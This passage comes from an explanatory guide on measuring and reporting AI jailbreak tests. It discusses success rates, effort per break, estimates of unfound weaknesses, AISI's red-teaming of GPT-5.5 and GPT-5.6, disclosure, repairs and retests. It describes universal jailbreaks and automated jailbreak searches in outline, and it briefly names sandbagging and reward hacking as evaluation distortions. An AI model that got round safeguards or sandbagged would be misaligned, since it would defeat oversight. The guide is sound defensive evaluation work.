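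A high jailbreak success rate may only mean that the questions were harmless. One widely cited study reported success rates above 80% for jailbreaks on political requests that OpenAI supposedly prohibited. Chouldechova's team read the ten questions and judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed.

### Hours and dollars per break

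An *effort curve* shows what share of testers have broken the mechanism after each hour of work. It has to include the testers who never succeed. Suppose three of the chemistry company's twelve testers first break the filter after 10, 20 and 30 hours, and the other nine work for 60 hours without success. The three successful testers took 20 hours on average, which makes the filter sound weak. But if we count the nine testers' hours as well, the total is 600 hours for three first breaks, or 200 hours per break. On the effort curve, 25% of testers have broken the filter by 60 hours.

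Anthropic's production system is a more extreme case. The person who found the high-risk break reported spending 30 hours on it, while all the participants together spent an estimated 1,736. The 30 hours is more useful to a company worried about one gifted attacker, and the total is more useful to one that wants to know how often a comparable group would succeed.

The longest minimum discovery time among the paper's systems is 30 hours. The paper warns that such figures depend heavily on how much testing a system received. When more people test a system, the luckiest of them is likely to succeed sooner, and the production system received the fewest queries.

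A flattening curve may mean that the remaining holes are hard to find or that testers have lost interest. Readers can tell these apart only if the report shows how many people were still testing at each point.

The number of hours is uncertain. People rarely time their work, and someone who is proud of a difficult break may overstate how long it took. Usage logs are less subjective, but they don't include the time a tester spends thinking or practising on another system. The 90% interval that Sharma and colleagues gave for the first bounty ran from 31% below their estimate to 57% above it. The production estimate also comes from logs but has no published interval. If its relative error is similar, the 1,736 hours could be between about 1,200 and 2,700. Since no break worked on all eight questions, the upper limit on the rate of such breaks would then be between one per 400 hours and one per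 900 hours.

*Cost per break* is the hours multiplied by a wage, plus computing and other expenses. At $90 an hour, the rate in the chemistry company's plan, the production system's high-risk break cost about $156,000 in labour. But that figure rests on a single break. The 95% interval for the expected number of breaks from the same effort runs from about 0.025 to 5.6, so the labour cost per break could be anywhere from $28,000 to $6 million. Prize amounts can't be used to estimate this cost, because the $25,000 to $35,000 maximum in these bounties shows what Anthropic was willing to pay, not what an attacker would have to spend.

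The first break takes the most effort. If its finder posts the method online, the next attacker may need only a few minutes. Effort per break is therefore a reasonable measure of how hard a method is to discover, but it is little help in predicting how long the protection will last afterwards.

### Estimating the weaknesses nobody found

An earlier example used the overlap between two teams to estimate how many weaknesses remain. Biologists use the same method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate animal populations. Suppose one team finds 12 weaknesses in the chemistry filter, another finds nine, and three are the same, which makes 18 in all. The second team found three of the first team's 12 weaknesses, or a quarter. If it also found a quarter of all the weaknesses, its nine finds imply a total of

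12 × 9 / 3 = 36

About half of them would then still be undiscovered. The estimate would have been 27 with four shared weaknesses and 54 with two.

The method usually underestimates the total because some weaknesses are harder to find than others, and the error can be large. Suppose the filter has two obvious weaknesses, which both teams find, and 70 obscure ones. The first team finds ten of the obscure ones and the second finds seven. On average, they would have one obscure weakness in common, so the counts would again be 12, nine and three. The true total is 72, twice the estimate.

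Other circumstances make the estimate too high. A team of chemists and a team of programmers may look in different places and overlap very little, even if they have found nearly everything between them. The overlap will also be too small if the company fixes the first team's finds before the second team starts. If the teams share tips, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. Staff also have to decide when two reports describe the same weakness, and splitting or merging a few reports can change the estimate considerably.

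Even a good estimate covers only the weaknesses that teams like these could find. The company should treat the estimate of 36 as a reason to keep looking, and it shouldn't announce that exactly 18 remain.

### What common headlines support

The table gives the strongest claim that each headline can support, using the examples above.

| Headline | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| "No breaks in 200 attempts" | If the attempts were independent and the grading was sound, the success rate for attempts like these is probably below 1.5% |
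| "Zero leaks in 15,000 attacks" by an attacker who learns | This attacker failed in every campaign; with three campaigns on a configuration, the success rate per campaign could still be as high as 63% |
| "Half as many breaks per query as the old system" | Testers found fewer breaks; with counts of 2 and 13, chance could easily explain the difference |
| "No universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours" | These participants found no method that answered all eight questions; one method answered at least six |
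| "Our attack succeeds 89% of the time and theirs 31%" | Nothing about which is better, unless both had the same questions, number of tries and grading |
| "An expert needed 30 hours to break it" | One person who succeeded reported 30 hours; the time others would need depends on the failures too |
| "A break costs $156,000" | One group spent about that much labour on one break; reusing the method may cost almost nothing |
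| "We repaired all 18 weaknesses" | If a retest confirms the repairs, those 18 methods no longer work; a small overlap between teams suggests that many others do |
| "Testers broke it once" | The mechanism can fail under the tested conditions, which refutes any claim that it can't |

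## Reporting, repairing and testing again

Suppose the chemistry company publishes one sentence about its outside test: "Independent experts attacked our filter, and we fixed everything they found." A reader can't tell from this whether the test was excellent or nearly worthless, because it leaves out who the experts were, how long they worked, which version they attacked, and whether anybody attacked the repaired version.

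### What a report has to contain

OpenAI ends its May 2026 playbook with a list of details that evaluation standards should require, subject to security and confidentiality. In shortened form, the list covers:

- **The claim:** whether the test compares systems, estimates a capability or tests safeguards.
- **The content:** enough about the tasks to show which skills or failures the test covers.
- **The tested system:** the model, its reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards.
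- **The budget:** turns, tokens, attempts, time and cost, including the expected cost of a success where that applies.
- **The elicitation:** how testers drew out the result, and how closely the test matches the broader claim.
- **The validity checks:** how testers looked for distortions, and how confirmed cases changed the score.

The distortions include reward hacking, contamination, sandbagging, refusals and what OpenAI calls broken problems, such as tasks with missing files or wrong answer keys. A filter test has a similar problem if it includes a dangerous question that the model can't answer even with the filter off.

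The list covers how a test was run but leaves out the people who ran it. Readers also need to know who chose and paid the testers, what other business the testers have with the developer, and whether the developer could veto the report. A report on a safety mechanism should also include the criterion for a break, every outcome including the failed attempts, any departure from the plan, and what information was withheld and why. A company that planned 60 hours of testing and stopped after 40 may have had a harmless reason, but readers can't judge that reason unless the change is reported.

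### AISI's test of GPT-5.5

The UK's AISI tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards before OpenAI released the model in April 2026. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse malicious requests and could restrict or ban accounts. A fast classifier also picked out conversations about cybersecurity, and a second model judged the answers in those conversations and blocked the high-risk ones. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), AISI received a version of the model representative of the launch and another with reduced refusals. The safeguards restricted a real capability, since AISI also found that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts.

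The universal jailbreak that AISI's experts developed in six hours also worked when the model acted as an agent over many turns. OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguards, but the card doesn't describe these updates. AISI could not verify that the final configuration worked, because the version it received had a configuration problem.

The launch configuration blocked the verified high-severity jailbreaks from OpenAI's other outside red-teamers, but the card treats their work separately from AISI's test and doesn't specify whether AISI's jailbreak was among those blocked. The card does show that experts broke an earlier configuration in six hours and that AISI had not confirmed the repair at launch. OpenAI deserves some credit for reporting the failed check as well as the repair.

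### What developers disclose

The table compares that account with OpenAI's account of AISI's later test of GPT-5.6 and with the published paper on Anthropic's first bounty.

| Item | GPT-5.5, AISI's test | GPT-5.6, AISI's test | Anthropic's first bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | AISI experts; number not given | The same | An estimated 183 active participants |
| Access | Two versions of the model; access to the safeguards' internals not described | The monitor's reasoning, exact policy wording and live classifier labels | An outline of the design, and which answers passed |
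| Effort | Six hours to develop the jailbreak; total not given | Often within hours; total not given | An estimated 4,720 hours, with an interval |
| Criterion | Prohibited answers to all the malicious requests supplied; number of requests not given | Universal jailbreaks; threshold not given | All ten questions, with at least half the points of an unprotected model's answer |
| Failed attempts | Not given | Not given | Number of reports at different levels of success |
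| Test of the repaired version | AISI could not verify it | Several rounds, but no AISI result for the fixes in place at launch | The bounty did not cover the later, less strict version |

The comparison somewhat favors Anthropic, because a research paper has more room than a few paragraphs in a system card. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* is a closer match. It reports that the two government institutes tested several versions of the company's Constitutional Classifiers and found a range of vulnerabilities, some of them after deployment. In another document, Anthropic distinguishes large-scale red-teaming of earlier classifier versions from recent tests of release candidates. Every developer should make this distinction, because evidence about an earlier version is easy to mistake for evidence about the released one.

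Testers' reports can give readers figures they would not otherwise have. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the main GPT-5.6 model correctly answered 99% of safe biology prompts and refused 66% of high-risk ones, compared with over 90% for the best models. OpenAI ran its own test with severe biology prompts and judged 94.3% of the same model's responses "not unsafe". The two results are compatible because the prompts differed and a model can give a harmless answer without refusing, but a reader who saw only one result would get a very different impression of the model.

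### Reporting a break privately

Someone who finds a way to break the mechanism should normally report it privately to the developer before making it public. Under this practice, which security researchers call coordinated disclosure, the developer repairs the flaw and the two sides agree on when to publish. Without a deadline, the developer can postpone the repair indefinitely. If the deadline is too short, the finder may publish a working method before the developer has repaired the flaw.

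Separate disclosure rules for the finding and the method solve much of this problem. The chemistry company could promise to acknowledge a report within two days, block the reported attack within a week and finish a retest within 60 days. On day 60 the finder may publish that she broke the filter, how long it took and how serious the break was, even if the company has repaired nothing. She holds back the method for as long as it still works, and never publishes the dangerous answers. If criminals are already using the method, the company should restrict the affected product immediately.

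Developers also withhold details. OpenAI based the safeguards part of its GPT-5.6 card on a longer internal report and removed information that might help attackers. It also withheld its scenarios for novel biological threats from the public, but showed them to selected third parties, who helped it develop six new test tasks. The AI Security Institute similarly recommends that outsiders review a developer's whole safety argument and that the public get a version that may have redactions.

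Redaction is acceptable if somebody without a stake in the result can still check the finding. For the chemistry filter, the public report can give the number of questions broken, the hours spent, the affected products and the general type of weakness. The prompts and answers go into a sealed record, and a second laboratory uses it to reproduce the break and publishes whether it succeeded. The company can also publish a cryptographic *hash* of the record, a short code calculated from the file. Changing one character in the file would change the code, so an auditor can check a year later that nobody has edited the record. (The hash can't show that the record was honest to begin with, which is why the second laboratory is needed.)

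### Shared flaw reports

A method that breaks one company's filter may also break its competitors' filters, but the finder usually has to tell each company separately. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports. The forms had between seven and 53 fields. Most recorded the model's name but not the details developers need to repair the flaw, such as the model's version or whether the reporter had used the website or another company's product. Only two forms asked whether the flaw was already public or soon would be. The study found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors.

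Their remedy is a shared reporting form, which builds on a 2025 paper that Longpre also led. It covers any flaw and begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has caused harm, whether somebody could misuse it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because merely possessing or submitting the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise the reporter fills in between six and 30 fields. The program turns the answers into a machine-readable report, which the reporter can download or send to several developers, security agencies and flaw databases at once.

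The form would save reporters a lot of repetition, and the team has worked with organisations including Hugging Face and CERT, a software security centre. The form is less certain to speed up repairs. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had found, and the team improved the form in response, but Longpre and colleagues leave it to later research to measure whether people report more flaws or developers handle them faster. They also warn that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, so FLARE-AI doesn't store reports, though every recipient still gets a copy. Someone who finds a serious jailbreak should probably send the method only to developers whose systems she has reason to think it affects, and send everyone else a short description.

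### Blocking an attack or repairing its cause

Suppose a tester gets past the chemistry filter in a long conversation because the engineers trained it only on single questions. They could quickly block her exact wording, but somebody who changed a few words might still get through. They could train the filter on 500 similar conversations, which would probably stop close variations. Or they could retrain it on many kinds of long conversation and add such conversations to their nightly tests. Only the last option deals with the cause, including the gap in testing that let the fault through. The quick block is still worth having because it gives the engineers time to work on the cause, but the company shouldn't report it as a repair.

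OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card gives a well-measured example of a repair. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, then tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model succeeded on 83.0% of tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly reduced the model's capability. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded 10.0% of the time at first and never after OpenAI added further protections.

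The run without blocking makes the zero much more convincing because it rules out the explanation that the attack had made the model incompetent. But the zero applies to only one attack, and AISI expected more testing of GPT-5.6 to find others.

A repair can also cause the system to refuse harmless requests. The chemistry company could stop the tester's attack completely by refusing every conversation longer than five messages, but most of the people it turned away would be students. The company therefore has to measure false refusals again after each repair. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5.6's stricter cyber safeguards can hinder harmless users, and lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

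### What a retest needs

A retest of the chemistry filter should have four parts:

1. Staff run the original attack equally often on the old and the repaired version. If it now fails on both, something other than the repair has changed.
2. The person who found the attack learns what the company repaired and tries to get around it.
3. New testers attack the repaired version under the original threat model.
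4. Staff rerun earlier attacks and the harmless questions.

Rerunning the original attack shows whether the repair stops it, but not much more, because the engineers built the repair around that attack and it is no longer held out. New attackers may find other weaknesses, including ones the repair introduced. But they might not test the old weakness, so a retest with only new attackers could miss a failed repair.

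OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes running regression tests on GPT-6 Astra with known jailbreaks and continuing internal and external red-teaming to find new ones. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. How well this improvement predicts resistance to new attacks depends on how much the test jailbreaks differed from those OpenAI used in training.

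The length of the retest also matters. Suppose testers find a particular hole after *T* hours on average and are equally likely to find it in any hour. The chance that they miss it in *t* hours is then

e^(−*t*/*T*)

If the average discovery time *T* is six hours, as AISI's experience with GPT-5.5 might suggest, a three-hour retest of an unrepaired system would find nothing 61% of the time, and an 18-hour retest would find nothing 5% of the time. A retest should therefore last at least three times as long as the original discovery took. Even that may be too short, because the first testers could have been lucky. If the true average were 117 hours, they would have had a 5% chance of finding the flaw within six hours.

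The GPT-5.5 case suggests two more precautions. The contract should reserve days for the retest, because otherwise the launch date will leave no time for it. Before the testers start, both sides should also compare the test settings with those planned for release and try a few requests whose results they already know, so that they still have time to correct any wrong settings.

### When a result expires

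A test result applies only to the configuration tested and the attackers it faced at the time. The company should decide in advance which changes will invalidate the result, so that it doesn't discover in the week of a launch that it needs another 720 hours of testing.

| Change | Why the old result may no longer apply | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new or further-trained main model | It may refuse less or know more, so answers that used to be useless may now be dangerous | The whole test |
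| New tools, longer conversations or more reasoning | Attackers have new routes, and the model can do more | Attacks on the new feature, and all earlier attacks |
| A retrained filter, new threshold or new content policy | The mechanism is different | Earlier attacks, new attackers and harmless questions |
| A new app, language or business customer | Traffic may bypass the filter or use a weaker setting | A check that the filter sees every answer, then a short attack |
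| A public jailbreak or leaked design | Attackers start with knowledge the testers lacked | The public method at once, then new attacks that build on it |
| Much better or cheaper attack software | The same 60 hours and $500 go further | The test with the new software and the old budget |
| No known change for six months | Somebody may have missed one | Earlier attacks and a short adaptive test |

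Two products released on the same day can need separate test results. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra have classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity while it writes, and OpenAI trains these separately for each model because the patterns differ. Luna, the smallest of the three models, doesn't have them, so finding no problems in a test of Sol would be weak evidence about Luna. GPT-5.5 Pro, by contrast, is GPT-5.5 with more computing per answer. OpenAI mostly relies on GPT-5.5's safety results for Pro, and tests Pro separately where it thinks the extra computing could matter. That seems reasonable for ordinary refusals. For a cyber safeguard, the developer should explain why it relies on GPT-5.5's results, since more computing can make the model better at carrying out the attack.

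Changes on the attackers' side are harder to notice because nobody at the company makes them. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked login details. The chemistry company may not be able to afford that, but it can assign someone to read the public forums every week and give that person the authority to order a retest.

### A model report

The report below follows the plan the chemistry company wrote before its test. It covers the failed first test and the retest, since a report on the retest alone would suggest that the filter passed the first time. All names, dates and figures are invented.

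| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Nobody with school chemistry, an ordinary account and $500 can get usable answers to five or more of 50 dangerous questions in 60 hours over 30 days. The filter blocks at most 1% of harmless chemistry questions |
| Result | False for filter 7. Filter 8 passed with a minor break |
| Version | Public chatbot 3.2, release settings, web search on. Filter 7 from 1 to 30 April; filter 8 from 1 to 30 June |
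| Testers | Twelve people in April and twelve others in June, chosen by an outside firm with no other business with the company. Each earned $90 an hour, whatever the result |
| Access | Ordinary accounts. Testers knew that a filter existed but not how it worked |
| Effort | April: 682 hours and 9,180 answers. June: 720 hours and 10,040 answers. No tester spent more than $410 |
| Criterion | Two chemists, unaware of whose answer they were reading, found a usable step according to the written guide; a third settled disagreements |
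| Outcome, filter 7 | One tester broke seven questions, two broke one each, and nine broke none |
| Repair | Engineers retrained the filter on long conversations and added these to the nightly tests |
| Outcome, filter 8 | The seven-question attack worked in 38 of 50 runs on filter 7 and none of 50 on filter 8. Its finder spent 20 more hours on variations without success. Of the new testers, one broke two questions and eleven broke none |
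| False refusals | Filter 7: 16 of 2,000. Filter 8: 18 of 2,000 |
| Validity checks | With the filter off, the model gave usable answers to 46 of the 50 questions. In April the chemists read all 212 answers the automated grader flagged and 500 of the 8,968 it rejected. They found no missed breaks in the sample, but up to about 54 could remain among the rejected answers |
| Departures from the plan | One April tester left after 22 hours because of illness. The plan required at least ten to finish, and eleven did |
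| Withheld | Prompts and dangerous answers, because they could help an attacker. A second laboratory reproduced the seven-question break from the sealed record. The company could remove nothing else |
| Decision | Repair the minor break, then release. Filter 8.1 went out on 8 July after staff had rerun every earlier attack without success and measured 19 false refusals in 2,000 |
| Not covered | Filter 8.1 has faced no new attackers. Nobody tested the version sold to other businesses |
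| Expiry | 8 January, or earlier if the model, filter, tools or products change, or if a new public jailbreak works |
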